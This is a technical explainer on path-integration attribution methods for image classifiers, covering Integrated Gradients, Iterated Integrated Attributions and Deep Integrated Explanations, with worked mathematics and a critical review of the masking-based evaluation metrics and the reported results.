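# Barkan and Koenigstein's path-integration methods for explaining vision models

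## Integrated Gradients and the tests used to compare explanation maps

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each of its classes, such as "goldfinch" or "snowmobile". Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone why a picture received a high goldfinch score. A common response is to compute an explanation map, a heatmap that shows how much each region of the picture contributed to the score for one class. There are many ways to compute one, and they often give quite different maps for the same picture. Path-integration methods are one family. They start with a picture that stands for missing information (plain black, for instance), turn it step by step into the real picture, and add up how strongly each pixel moves the score along the way.

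Oren Barkan of the Open University of Israel and Noam Koenigstein of Tel Aviv University have extended this family of methods in a series of papers with Yehonatan Elisha and other co-authors. The first, *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, appeared at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2023. *Deep Integrated Explanations* followed at CIKM and *Stochastic Integrated Explanations* at ICDM the same year, and two papers on the choice of starting point appeared at CIKM 2024 and AAAI 2025. All of them build on Integrated Gradients, which three Google researchers, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The evidence for the newer methods consists largely of numerical tests against Integrated Gradients and other rival methods, so readers need to understand both the original method and the tests to interpret the comparisons.

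### Gradients and the two kinds of network

The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel's value changes slightly and all other pixels stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel, and some of the earliest maps displayed it directly. Their weakness is saturation, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with the one-input network $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is therefore zero, even though the output is 1 rather than 0 entirely because of the input. Real classifiers behave similarly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), published in the online journal Distill, plots the score of the correct class as a baseline image fades into a photograph, and the score rises sharply early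 on and then barely changes.

The methods in this series work on two kinds of network. One is the convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid of values that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs, and later layers combine these grids into detectors for larger objects. The grids usually get coarser in later layers. In ResNet101, one of the networks in the tests, the grids in the last convolutional layer are only 7 by 7.

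Grad-CAM, a 2017 method and the main rival besides Integrated Gradients, works at the last convolutional layer. It weights each activation map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds up the weighted maps. The result is smooth and blocky because the method stretches a 7-by-7 grid over the whole picture.

A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches (a 14-by-14 grid in the models here) and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. One extra token collects the information from which the network predicts the class. Each layer has several attention matrices, or "heads", which hold the weights by which each token draws information from the others. Integrated Gradients uses only the pixels, the score and the gradients of the score with respect to the pixels, so it works the same way on transformers and convolutional networks. Methods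 that also use a network's internal values need to treat the two somewhat differently, because a transformer has attention matrices where a convolutional network has activation maps.

### The formula, and what it leaves open

Let $F$ be the score for one class, $x$ the picture and $x'$ the baseline. Integrated Gradients assigns to pixel $i$ the attribution

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da.$$

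As $a$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x' + a(x-x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the picture. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the distance the pixel travels. In the saturated example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the input receives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output.

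A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $n$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx \frac{x_i - x'_i}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. For a colour image, Barkan and colleagues then average over the three colour channels to get a two-dimensional map.

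Completeness means that the attributions of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the score at the picture and the score at the baseline. At each small step along the path, the chain rule splits the change in the score into one term per pixel, and summing these terms over the whole path gives the total change. Completeness also provides a practical check on $n$, which is too small if the attributions do not add up to this difference.

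A two-variable function shows how much this guarantees. The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ equals 6 at the point $(2,3)$, and its gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$. The straight line from the baseline $(0,0)$ passes through the points $(2a, 3a)$, so $x_1$ receives $2\int_0^1 3a\,da = 3$ and $x_2$ receives $3\int_0^1 2a\,da = 3$. (Ten steps of the sum give 3.3 each, for a total of 6.6, which is 10% too high; a hundred steps give a total of 6.06.) If the baseline moves to $(1,0)$, where $f$ is also zero, $x_1$ receives 1.5 and $x_2$ receives 4.5. If the baseline stays at $(0,0)$ but the path raises $x_1$ from 0 to 2 before raising $x_2$ from 0 to 3, $x_1$ receives 0 and $x_2$ receives all 6, because changing $x_1$ doesn't alter the product while $x_2$ is zero.

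The attributions sum to 6 in all three cases, but they differ almost completely in which input they show as important. Completeness therefore doesn't determine which baseline or path to use.

Sundararajan and colleagues knew this and argued for the straight line because of symmetry. If two inputs play the same role in the function and have the same values at both ends of the path, they ought to get equal shares. At $(2,2)$ the straight line from $(0,0)$ gives each input 2, while the one-at-a-time path gives 0 and 4. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always respects symmetry. The theorem covers only methods that use a single path. Averaging over every order in which the inputs could change also respects symmetry, and it can give a different result. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients assigns everything to $x_1$, while the averaging method assigns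 one half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method over the other is "somewhat subjective". A recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), counts several other sets of axioms that single out the straight line, but adds that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The symmetry argument is open to further doubt for images, because the condition ignores where two pixels are in the picture.

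The baseline causes a more visible problem. Because of the factor $x_i - x'_i$, a pixel that equals its baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, regardless of its gradients. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no attribution, even if the network recognises the animal by them. A white baseline does the same to white pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example: with an all-zeros baseline, a patient whose blood sugar is zero would get no attribution for blood sugar, though the reading is fatal. Zero attribution is appropriate for missing features, which the baseline is meant to represent, but the formula cannot distinguish a missing feature from one that is actually black. The later papers in the series choose among five types of baseline.

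Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, describe a problem that a better baseline colour would not solve. They construct a function in which $x_1$ has four times the weight of $x_2$ around the input, while the weights are reversed nearer the baseline. The straight line from baseline to input crosses both regions, so the sum includes gradients from the region near the baseline, and for inputs just past the boundary $x_2$ gets the larger share of the attribution. They also cite a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that, for networks made of linear pieces, no map can in general both satisfy completeness and depend only on the piece around the input. Most of the methods in this series give up completeness.

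Two rival methods from Google preserve the completeness of Integrated Gradients but integrate along different paths. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) trace part of the speckle in Integrated Gradients maps to large gradients on irrelevant pixels along the straight-line path. At each step, their method moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients (the lowest tenth) toward their final values. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) present Blur Integrated Gradients, which follows a path from a fully blurred copy of the picture to the sharp one, so the user doesn't need to choose a separate baseline.

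### The eight tests

No one knows the true explanation of a network's prediction, so researchers can't check a map against it. Instead, they usually use masking tests, which hide or reveal parts of the picture in the order the map ranks them and measure how the prediction changes. Barkan and colleagues run eight such tests on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They use three convolutional networks (ResNet101, DenseNet201 and ConvNext-Base) and two vision transformers (ViT-Base and ViT-Small). For each picture, they make one map for the class the network scores highest (the predicted class) and one for the correct class (the target class).

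| Test | Procedure | Quantity | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS (positive perturbation) | Black out pixels, most important first | How long the prediction survives | Lower |
| NEG (negative perturbation) | Black out pixels, least important first | How long the prediction survives | Higher |
| DEL (deletion) | Black out pixels, most important first | Probability of the class | Lower |
| INS (insertion) | Reveal pixels, most important first | Probability of the class | Higher |
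| ADP (average drop) | Multiply the picture by its map | Average percentage loss of confidence | Lower |
| PIC (increase in confidence) | Multiply the picture by its map | Percentage of pictures that gain confidence | Higher |
| AIC (accuracy information curve) | Sharpen a blurred picture, most important areas first | Accuracy against information content | Higher |
| SIC (softmax information curve) | Sharpen a blurred picture, most important areas first | Softmax output against information content | Higher |

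The first four tests proceed in steps of 10% of the pixels, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. POS and NEG measure only whether the top class has changed, while DEL and INS measure its probability. Higher is better for NEG, as the main paper states, because removing irrelevant pixels should not change the prediction. The *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* mistakenly list "lower" as better.

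For the average drop, let $Y_i$ be the confidence in the class for picture $i$ and $O_i$ the confidence after multiplying the picture by its map, which dims whatever the map ranks low. Over $N$ pictures,

$$\mathrm{ADP} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}, \qquad \mathrm{PIC} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(Y_i < O_i),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A gain in confidence is possible because a good mask may remove a distracting background.

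The information curves approximate the information in a partly sharpened picture by its compressed file size. The supplement describes SIC's vertical axis as the entropy of the output of softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Entropy measures the network's uncertainty, which fits badly with "higher is better", so the axis is more naturally read as the probability of the class.

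The eight tests are not eight separate pieces of evidence, because some of them use the same masked pictures. When the filler is black, a picture that shows only its highest-ranked 30% of pixels is identical to one that has lost its lowest-ranked 70%. INS and NEG therefore use the same series of pictures in opposite orders, while DEL and POS share another series in the same order. Apart from the order, the tests in each pair differ only in the quantity on the vertical axis.

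The authors also test how closely the maps match hand-drawn outlines of objects, using 4,276 images from ImageNet-Segmentation, 5,000 from COCO and 1,449 from PASCAL VOC. They measure the match with pixel accuracy, mean intersection-over-union, mean average precision and mean F1. Finally, two sanity checks replace the trained network with one whose weights have been randomised or one trained on shuffled labels. The map should change a great deal. If it stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network has learned.

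### How far to trust the scores

ADP is the easiest test to fool. A map that is 1 everywhere explains nothing, but it leaves the picture unchanged, so confidence cannot drop and the map gets a perfect score of 0. Barkan and colleagues call the metric problematic for this reason but keep it for comparison with earlier work. PIC exposes such a map, because confidence does not rise either. It would probably not expose a map that is 1 almost everywhere, because a tiny change to the picture can raise confidence as easily as lower it. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that a deliberately absurd map called Fake-CAM can outscore leading methods on existing metrics, and that rankings by insertion, deletion and two related tests often disagree.

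A deeper worry about all the tests that black out pixels is that the score may fall only because a photograph with a third of its pixels missing looks unlike anything in the training set. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 and turned to axioms because of it. The objection also applies to some extent to their own method, because a half-faded photograph is an unusual input too.

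Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, measured how well different tests separate real explanation maps from random ones. A sound test should separate them clearly. The study carries some weight here because Chefer and Wolf, with Shir Gur, devised the POS and NEG protocol that Barkan and colleagues follow. Cohen and her co-authors rescaled each test's scores to a common range and took the average distance between the real methods and a random map. For pixel deletion, the distance was between 0.18 and 0.32 across four networks. They then tried a replacement test, in which an image generator repaints the most important patches to resemble the network's second-choice class, and a map gets credit only if the prediction switches to that class. The distances rose to between 0.49 and 0.69. On the one vision transformer in the study,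 though, masking by blurring did just as well (0.59, against 0.57 for the replacement test), so the choice of filler accounts for much of the problem with pixel deletion.

The most recent evidence also suggests that deletion scores depend on how the test hides patches, though with more caveats. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared explanation methods on a transformer that reads breast MRI scans. With black masking, all the methods had deletion scores between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random ranking scored 0.355. When the researchers instead removed the hidden patches from the attention computation, the random ranking rose to 0.512, while Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted rollout scored 0.336. Changing the test thus made the same maps look clearly informative instead of useless. The numbers can't be assumed to hold for ImageNet, because the black value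 was far outside the range of the scans, which makes it a harsher change than a black pixel in an ordinary photograph, and the network was right only 57% of the time on 116 test samples. The dependence on the filler is harder to dismiss, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which optimises maps directly for the insertion and deletion curves, uses two different fillers in its evaluation to guard against it.

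The filler used to replace erased pixels can also favour one baseline over another. In the Distill experiments, on 1,000 images, Integrated Gradients with a blurred baseline did especially well when the test erased pixels by blurring them. A baseline tends to score better when it represents missing pixels the same way the test does, so a later paper that selects its baseline by test score may be selecting for that match.

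The texture of a map may also affect its score. On convolutional networks, Cohen and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, whose maps scatter over the whole picture, ranked first with all three older fillers, while Grad-CAM or a related method ranked first on their own test. They suspect that scattered holes confuse a network more than one compact hole does. If they are right, Integrated Gradients, whose maps are also speckled, would look better than it should on POS and DEL. On NEG and INS it would be at a disadvantage, because the network would have to recognise an object from speckled remnants. A method with smooth maps would then win partly because they are smooth, whether or not they reflected the network more accurately.

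Segmentation scores avoid masking, but they measure how well a map matches the object's outline rather than which pixels the network used. A network may rely on the background. In one of the original paper's butterfly pictures, Integrated Gradients marks the leaf as well as the insect, and a segmentation score would count the leaf as an error. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a more extreme example, in which a network learned to classify handwritten digits from a code hidden in the top left corner of each image. A faithful map highlights that corner, which looks empty, while an edge detector with no access to the network outlines the digit and would score better. Barkan and colleagues accept that better segmentation does not imply better explanation and report the scores for comparability.

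The sanity checks set a minimum standard. A map that does not depend on the network will fail them, but passing does not make a map accurate. The Distill article also constructs a case in which a trained and an untrained network correctly produce matching maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness measure all poorly predicted how much the maps helped people. On ImageNet, the dataset used for most of the results in this series, none of the explanation methods in that study helped people.

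## Iterated Integrated Attributions: integrating over the image and the inner layers together

Barkan and colleagues developed Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) by combining the path used in Integrated Gradients with Grad-CAM's use of inner-layer values. Integrated Gradients doesn't use those values, and Grad-CAM uses only the ones produced by the original image. IIA interpolates the image, passes each version through the network, and then interpolates the values of an inner layer as well.

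### The iterated integral

The basic version, IIA2, interpolates the picture and the last layer before the classification head. With ten steps per level, it works like this on a convolutional network:

1. Make ten versions of the picture, from one-tenth brightness up to the picture itself.
2. Run each version through the network as far as the last layer and keep the activation maps.
3. For each of the ten sets of activation maps, make ten versions between a baseline and the full maps.
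4. Run all 100 versions through the classification head and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each.
5. Compute the integrand for each version, multiply it by the distance between baseline and full maps, and average over the 100 versions and over the channels. Then enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

Let $u$ be the activation maps that the network computes from the picture at brightness $a_0$, $r$ their baseline, and $v = r + a_1(u-r)$ the interpolated maps. Then

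$$M = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 (u-r)\circ q\;\,da_1\,da_0 \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(u_j-r_j)\circ q_{jk},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies element by element and $q$ is the integrand. The factor $u-r$ sits inside the outer integral because the activation maps are different for every version of the picture.

Interpolating the inner layer doesn't just repeat the interpolation of the image. Suppose a one-pixel image with value $x = 2$ feeds two inner units, $u_1 = x$ and $u_2 = \max(0, x-1)$, so the inner layer is $(2, 1)$. Halving the image gives $(1, 0)$, which removes the second feature. Halving the inner values gives $(1, 0.5)$, which keeps both features in the same proportion. With two steps per level and a zero baseline, Iterated Integrated Attributions visits $(0.5, 0)$, $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(2, 1)$. Integrated Gradients would visit only $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$.

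The general formula can integrate over any set of layers. Each layer $l$ has a switch $b_l$, and its interpolated values are $v_l = r_l + a_l^{\,b_l}(u_l - r_l)$. When $b_l = 0$, the factor $a_l^{\,b_l}$ equals 1, so the layer passes its values on unchanged. The formula reduces to Integrated Gradients when only the image's switch is on, the attributions are assigned to the pixels, and the integrand is the plain gradient. The double integral then becomes $(x-r)\circ\int_0^1 \partial F/\partial v\;da$, the formula from the previous section.

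A network with many layers has far too many combinations of switches to test them all, so Barkan and colleagues tried a few. Their main version, IIA3, adds the penultimate layer to IIA2, which gives it three nested integrals. They chose late layers because these respond to whole objects, while early layers respond mostly to edges.

### The integrand and baseline in each kind of network

On convolutional networks the integrand is activation times gradient, $q = v \circ \partial F/\partial v$. The activation shows where a filter's pattern appears, and the gradient shows how much the class score depends on the activation there. Barkan and colleagues expect the best explanations where both are large and consistent in sign. They base this on intuition, not a derivation, but co-author Yehonatan Elisha's master's thesis, *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023), reports that including the activation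 improved the maps in experiments on the group's next method. Including it also affects completeness, which the next section discusses.

The baseline $r$ for each activation map $u$ is the map's lowest value, repeated over the whole grid, so $u - r$ is never negative. A channel with the same value everywhere contributes nothing to the heatmap, even if the score depends on it. This seems reasonable because such a channel cannot highlight one region over another.

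Draelos and Carin (2020) proved in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that multiplying activations by their gradients at the last layer gives the same map as Grad-CAM in networks that average each final activation map and pass the averages to one linear layer. Averaging the activations makes the gradient equal at every location in a channel, so Grad-CAM loses no information when it averages the gradient. ResNet101 has this design, so at its last layer IIA2 adds only the distance factor and the two paths to Grad-CAM.

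In a vision transformer, the method interpolates attention matrices. Their entries are all positive, so Barkan and colleagues use zero as the baseline. A tenth of the way along the path, each token receives a tenth of the usual information from the others. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) had already interpolated from the zero matrix to the actual one in a language model, and found that heavily weighted connections to a separator token received little attribution.

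The integrand for transformers is Gradient Rollout. The *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* define it, for a network with $B$ layers, as

$$A'_b = I + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}(A_b \circ G_b), \qquad \mathrm{GR} = A'_1 A'_2 \cdots A'_B,$$

where $A_b$ holds the attention matrices of layer $b$, $G_b$ their gradients, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which accounts for the information each token carries forward by itself. The map comes from the attention of the token that collects information for the prediction. If $M_b$ stands for the averaged product in layer $b$, two layers multiply out to $I + M_1 + M_2 + M_1M_2$. The last term covers indirect routes, in which one patch affects another through a third. Barkan and colleagues report that adding the matrices works about as well as multiplying them, so the indirect routes seem to matter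 little.

This integrand by itself is close to GAE, a rival method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) introduced in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. GAE also multiplies each attention matrix by its gradient, averages over heads, adds the identity and combines the layers by multiplication, but it sets negative products to zero before averaging and multiplies the layers in the opposite order. GAE doesn't integrate along a path, so comparing it with IIA on a transformer comes fairly close to measuring what the paths add.

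### Cost

Ten steps per level give 100 combinations for IIA2 and 1,000 for IIA3. Most of them take little compute on a convolutional network. IIA2 runs ten images through the body of the network, and the 100 versions of the last layer pass only through the small classification head. The gradients also stop at the last layer, whereas Integrated Gradients computes them all the way back to the pixels.

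Barkan and colleagues argue that if the graphics processor can handle all the combinations in one batch, IIA takes about as long as Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM, and could in theory be faster than Integrated Gradients. This assumes enough memory for a batch of 100 or 1,000, which they call manageable on a high-performance processor. They don't say how many gigabytes this requires or report measured runtimes.

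A rough calculation supports them for ResNet101. One set of its last activation maps has 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 values, about 0.4 megabytes at four bytes per value, so 1,000 sets need 0.4 gigabytes and their gradients need another 0.4. Transformers are more demanding because Gradient Rollout needs the gradients of the attention matrices in every layer. ViT-Base has 12 layers of 12 heads, each with a 197-by-197 matrix. The gradients for 1,000 combinations would fill about 22 gigabytes, and the backward pass would have to run through the whole network.

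### Results

Barkan and colleagues report these scores for ResNet101 on ImageNet, with maps for the predicted class:

| Test | Better | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | IIA2 | IIA3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | Higher | 45.66 | 56.41 | 56.29 | 56.63 |
| POS | Lower | 17.24 | 17.82 | 16.62 | 16.19 |
| INS | Higher | 39.87 | 48.14 | 48.01 | 49.12 |
| DEL | Lower | 13.49 | 13.97 | 13.18 | 12.74 |
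| ADP | Lower | 37.52 | 17.87 | 12.79 | 12.84 |
| PIC | Higher | 19.94 | 36.69 | 42.96 | 42.91 |
| SIC | Higher | 54.67 | 76.91 | 78.52 | 79.92 |
| AIC | Higher | 51.92 | 74.36 | 75.49 | 76.12 |

IIA3 beats Integrated Gradients on every test, mostly by a wide margin. But Grad-CAM, which is six years older and much simpler, achieves 98% of that improvement on NEG, 89% on INS and 88% on SIC. IIA2 does slightly worse than Grad-CAM on NEG and INS. The clearest improvements over Grad-CAM are on ADP and PIC. On POS and DEL, Grad-CAM does a little worse than Integrated Gradients, and IIA3 does better than both.

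The pattern varies by network. On ConvNext-Base the lead over Grad-CAM is larger, at 57.19 against 52.86 on NEG and 51.23 against 45.65 on INS. Barkan and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms all its rivals. This is almost exactly right for IIA3 on convolutional networks, where it has the best score in 47 of 48 comparisons with ten rival methods and ties with LIFT-CAM on NEG for DenseNet201. *BEE* (2024), a later paper from the same group, includes IIA among the rival methods.

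On ViT-Base, again for the predicted class, IIA3 scores 57.68 on NEG and 14.96 on POS, while GAE scores 54.61 and 17.32. GAE is very similar to Gradient Rollout without a path, so these gaps are better evidence that integrating along paths helps than the gap to Integrated Gradients on ResNet101.

The segmentation tests do not include Integrated Gradients. With ResNet101 on ImageNet-Segmentation, IIA3 scores 54.68 and Grad-CAM scores 53.06 on mean intersection-over-union, which measures the overlap between the map and the object outline.

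Neither the paper nor its supplement gives error bars. For PIC, the standard error can still be estimated because the score is a simple percentage. With 50,000 pictures and a score near 43, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so chance variation between pictures does not explain the six-point lead over Grad-CAM. Estimating the standard error for the other tests would require the spread of scores between pictures, which the paper doesn't report. Without it, we can't tell whether a difference of 0.22 on NEG is due to chance.

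The supplement includes the sanity tests, run with IIA3 on VGG-19, an older convolutional network that is not among the five in the main results. The rank correlation with the original maps fell as the weights of more layers were randomised, starting from the last layer. Randomising one layer at a time also gave low correlations. In the label test, a network trained on shuffled labels until it was more than 95% accurate on its training images also produced maps that had little in common with the originals. IIA therefore passes the tests on VGG-19, but the supplement has no such test for a transformer, where the integrand is different.

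### What the ablation separates

An ablation removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes. Barkan and colleagues ran theirs for the target class, so the numbers differ slightly from those above. These are the ResNet101 results, with Grad-CAM's target-class scores added from their main comparison:

| Test | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Image only | Last layer only | Image and last layer (IIA2) | Image and penultimate layer |
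|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | 42.02 | 56.54 | 51.33 | 53.74 | 56.22 | 52.07 |
| POS | 16.93 | 17.65 | 19.94 | 21.76 | 16.69 | 12.61 |
| INS | 37.55 | 48.22 | 44.54 | 45.38 | 48.05 | 46.82 |
| DEL | 13.46 | 13.63 | 15.28 | 14.36 | 12.82 | 10.32 |
| ADP | 36.51 | 17.83 | 17.21 | 15.30 | 12.31 | 38.46 |
| PIC | 21.43 | 37.84 | 35.12 | 39.59 | 45.21 | 21.08 |
| SIC | 51.54 | 76.87 | 72.79 | 75.37 | 78.13 | 72.26 |
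| AIC | 52.71 | 72.49 | 68.87 | 71.29 | 75.88 | 67.28 |

The "Image only" variant follows the same kind of path as Integrated Gradients but computes activation times gradient at the last layer. This change accounts for about two-thirds of IIA2's gain over Integrated Gradients on NEG and INS and about four-fifths on ADP and SIC, but it makes POS and DEL worse. Most of the improvement on those four metrics thus comes from working at the last layer instead of at the pixels, which Grad-CAM had already done. However, the ablation cannot separate the effect of the layer from that of the integrand, because no variant uses plain gradients at the last layer.

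Both single-path variants do worse than Grad-CAM on six of the eight tests, and only the combination does better. Similarly, on ViT-Base, GAE beats both variants on NEG, POS, INS and DEL. The image-only variant does better than the last-layer variant on six of the eight ViT-Base tests, although Barkan and colleagues conclude that interpolating the last layer helps more than interpolating the image. A variant with no interpolation, which their formula allows, would have shown more directly what the paths contribute.

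The formula itself makes the benefit of the second path hard to explain on ResNet101. Because of the averaging and the single linear layer, the gradient $g$ of the raw class score stays the same along the whole inner path, and the inner integral has a closed form:

$$\int_0^1 (u-r)\,\big(r + a(u-r)\big)\,g\;da = \frac{g}{2}\,(u^2 - r^2).$$

Without the inner path, the corresponding term is $g\,u(u-r)$. Where the channel minimum is zero, which should be common because ResNet sets negative activations to zero, the two expressions differ only by a factor of 2 that disappears when the map is rescaled, so the image-only and IIA2 maps should be nearly identical. But NEG rises from 51.33 for the image-only map to 56.22 for IIA2, and ADP falls from 17.21 to 12.31. The experiments may have used the gradient of the probability after softmax, which does change along the path. The code may also differ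 from the printed formula.

### Narrow maps, broad maps and the scores

The oddest results are in the last column of the table, where interpolating the image and the penultimate layer gives by far the best POS and DEL scores, ahead even of IIA3 (15.78 and 12.16), but the worst ADP.

The penultimate layer of ResNet101 has a 14-by-14 grid, where each cell covers about 0.5% of the image, and the last layer has a 7-by-7 grid, where each cell covers about 2%. The first deletion step blacks out 10% of the pixels, which is roughly twenty fine cells or five coarse ones. The twenty fine cells can cover an animal's eyes, muzzle and ears, while the five coarse cells are large blocks that include some background. Barkan and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they also say that fewer pixels are removed with the finer map, which can't be right because each step removes the same share with either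 map.

Narrow maps get worse ADP scores, however, because they darken most of the picture and the network loses confidence. On ADP and PIC, the penultimate-layer variant scores almost the same as Integrated Gradients, which also produces sparse maps.

On ViT-Base, where all layers have the same 14-by-14 grid of patches, IIA2 beats the penultimate-layer variant on all eight tests. This is what one would expect if the finer grid caused the reversal on ResNet101. Shrinking the 14-by-14 maps to 7 by 7 and repeating the tests would settle the question, but "Iterated Integrated Attributions" does not include this experiment.

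A method can therefore score better on POS and DEL by making its maps narrower, or on ADP by making them broader, without reflecting the network any better. IIA3 improves on Grad-CAM in both groups of tests, so breadth alone cannot explain its results. Still, the tests should not be weighted equally. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared rankings of explanation methods under nine ways of filling in the missing pixels and found deletion too dependent on the filler to be reliable, on both a ResNet and a vision transformer. Insertion depended less on the filler, and on INS, IIA3 leads Grad-CAM by about one point on ResNet101.

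ADP looks even weaker. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) introduced Fake-CAM, which covers everything except one corner pixel and gets almost ideal scores on both ADP and PIC. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) checked several tests against known answers by pasting geometric shapes onto crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. They used the same backgrounds for every class, so only the shape could reveal the class. Average drop agreed least with the true maps, both here and on a second synthetic dataset, of birds. Yet IIA3's largest point gains over Grad-CAM on ResNet101 are on ADP and PIC.

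## Deep Integrated Explanations: one integral per layer, then an average

Deep Integrated Explanations (DIX) replaces the nested integrals of Iterated Integrated Attributions with a separate integral for each layer. The network processes the picture once, at full brightness. For each chosen layer, the method makes ten versions of that layer's values, evenly spaced between the baseline and the actual values, and runs them through the rest of the network to get a map. It then averages the maps from the last two layers (DIX2) or the last three (DIX3). DIX1 uses only the last layer and serves as a comparison. The baselines and integrands are the same as in the previous section, including Gradient Rollout for transformers.

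### The decomposition, and the step that breaks it

Let $u$ be the values at layer $l$, $r$ their baseline, and $F_l$ the part of the network that turns these values into the class score, so that $F_l(u) = F(x)$. Let $v(a)$ be a smooth path with $v(0) = r$ and $v(1) = u$. Barkan and colleagues start from the difference between the two scores:

$$F(x) - F_l(r) = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{da}F_l(v(a))\,da = \sum_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_l}{\partial v_i}\,\frac{dv_i}{da}\,da.$$

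The first equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus. The second is the chain rule, used as in the proof that Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, but with one term per element of the layer instead of one per pixel. Each element's attribution is its line integral. On a straight path, $dv_i/da$ is the constant $u_i - r_i$, and if the layer is the input image, the result is Integrated Gradients.

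Completeness therefore holds at any layer, but the reference score $F_l(r)$ changes from layer to layer. It is the network's score when every activation map in layer $l$ is flat, and it need not match the score of any image, even a black one.

The method that Barkan and colleagues actually use multiplies the gradient by the interpolated activation:

$$m_i = (u_i - r_i)\int_0^1 v_i\,\frac{\partial F_l}{\partial v_i}\,da.$$

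The extra factor $v_i$ doesn't come from the derivation. For $f(u) = u^2$ with $u = 3$ and baseline 0, the path is $v = 3a$ and the gradient is $2v = 6a$. Integrating the gradient alone gives $3\int_0^1 6a\,da = 9$, which is the true score difference. Integrating the product of $v$ and the gradient gives $3\int_0^1 3a \cdot 6a\,da = 18$.

Rescaling the map would remove a factor of 2 that applied to every element, but the factor differs between elements. In $f(u_1, u_2) = 4u_1 + u_2$ at the point $(1, 4)$, each input contributes 4 to the score of 8, and integrating the gradient alone gives each an attribution of 4. Integrating the product gives attributions of 2 to $u_1$ and 8 to $u_2$, because the product favours elements with large activations over elements with large weights.

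The product also depends on the scale of the layer's activations. If every activation in a layer were ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller, the network's predictions and the gradient-only map would stay the same, but the product map would grow tenfold. This matters when the method averages maps from several layers, because the printed formula doesn't first put them on a common scale.

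So the derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee anything about its output. Barkan and colleagues defend the method empirically, and their ablation supports them. DIX3 beats a gradient-only version on all eight tests with both ResNet101 and ViT-Base. On ResNet101 the differences are mostly between one and two points, but the difference on PIC is only 0.19, about the size of the standard error.

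### Averaging the layers

Different layers hold information at different resolutions, and averaging is a simple way to combine them. Barkan and colleagues also tried multiplying the last two maps element by element, which works like an intersection and almost removes evidence that appears in only one layer. Suppose one region scores 0.9 in one map and 0.1 in the other, while a second region scores 0.4 in both. The average ranks the first region higher (0.5 against 0.4), but the product ranks it lower (0.09 against 0.16).

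The product version was worse than DIX2 on all eight tests on both networks. On ResNet101 the drop was largest on PIC, from 40.21 to 28.46, and ADP worsened from 15.68 to 21.38. These two tests multiply the picture by the map. A product of two numbers below 1 is smaller than either, so the product map leaves more of the picture dark, which probably explains part of the loss.

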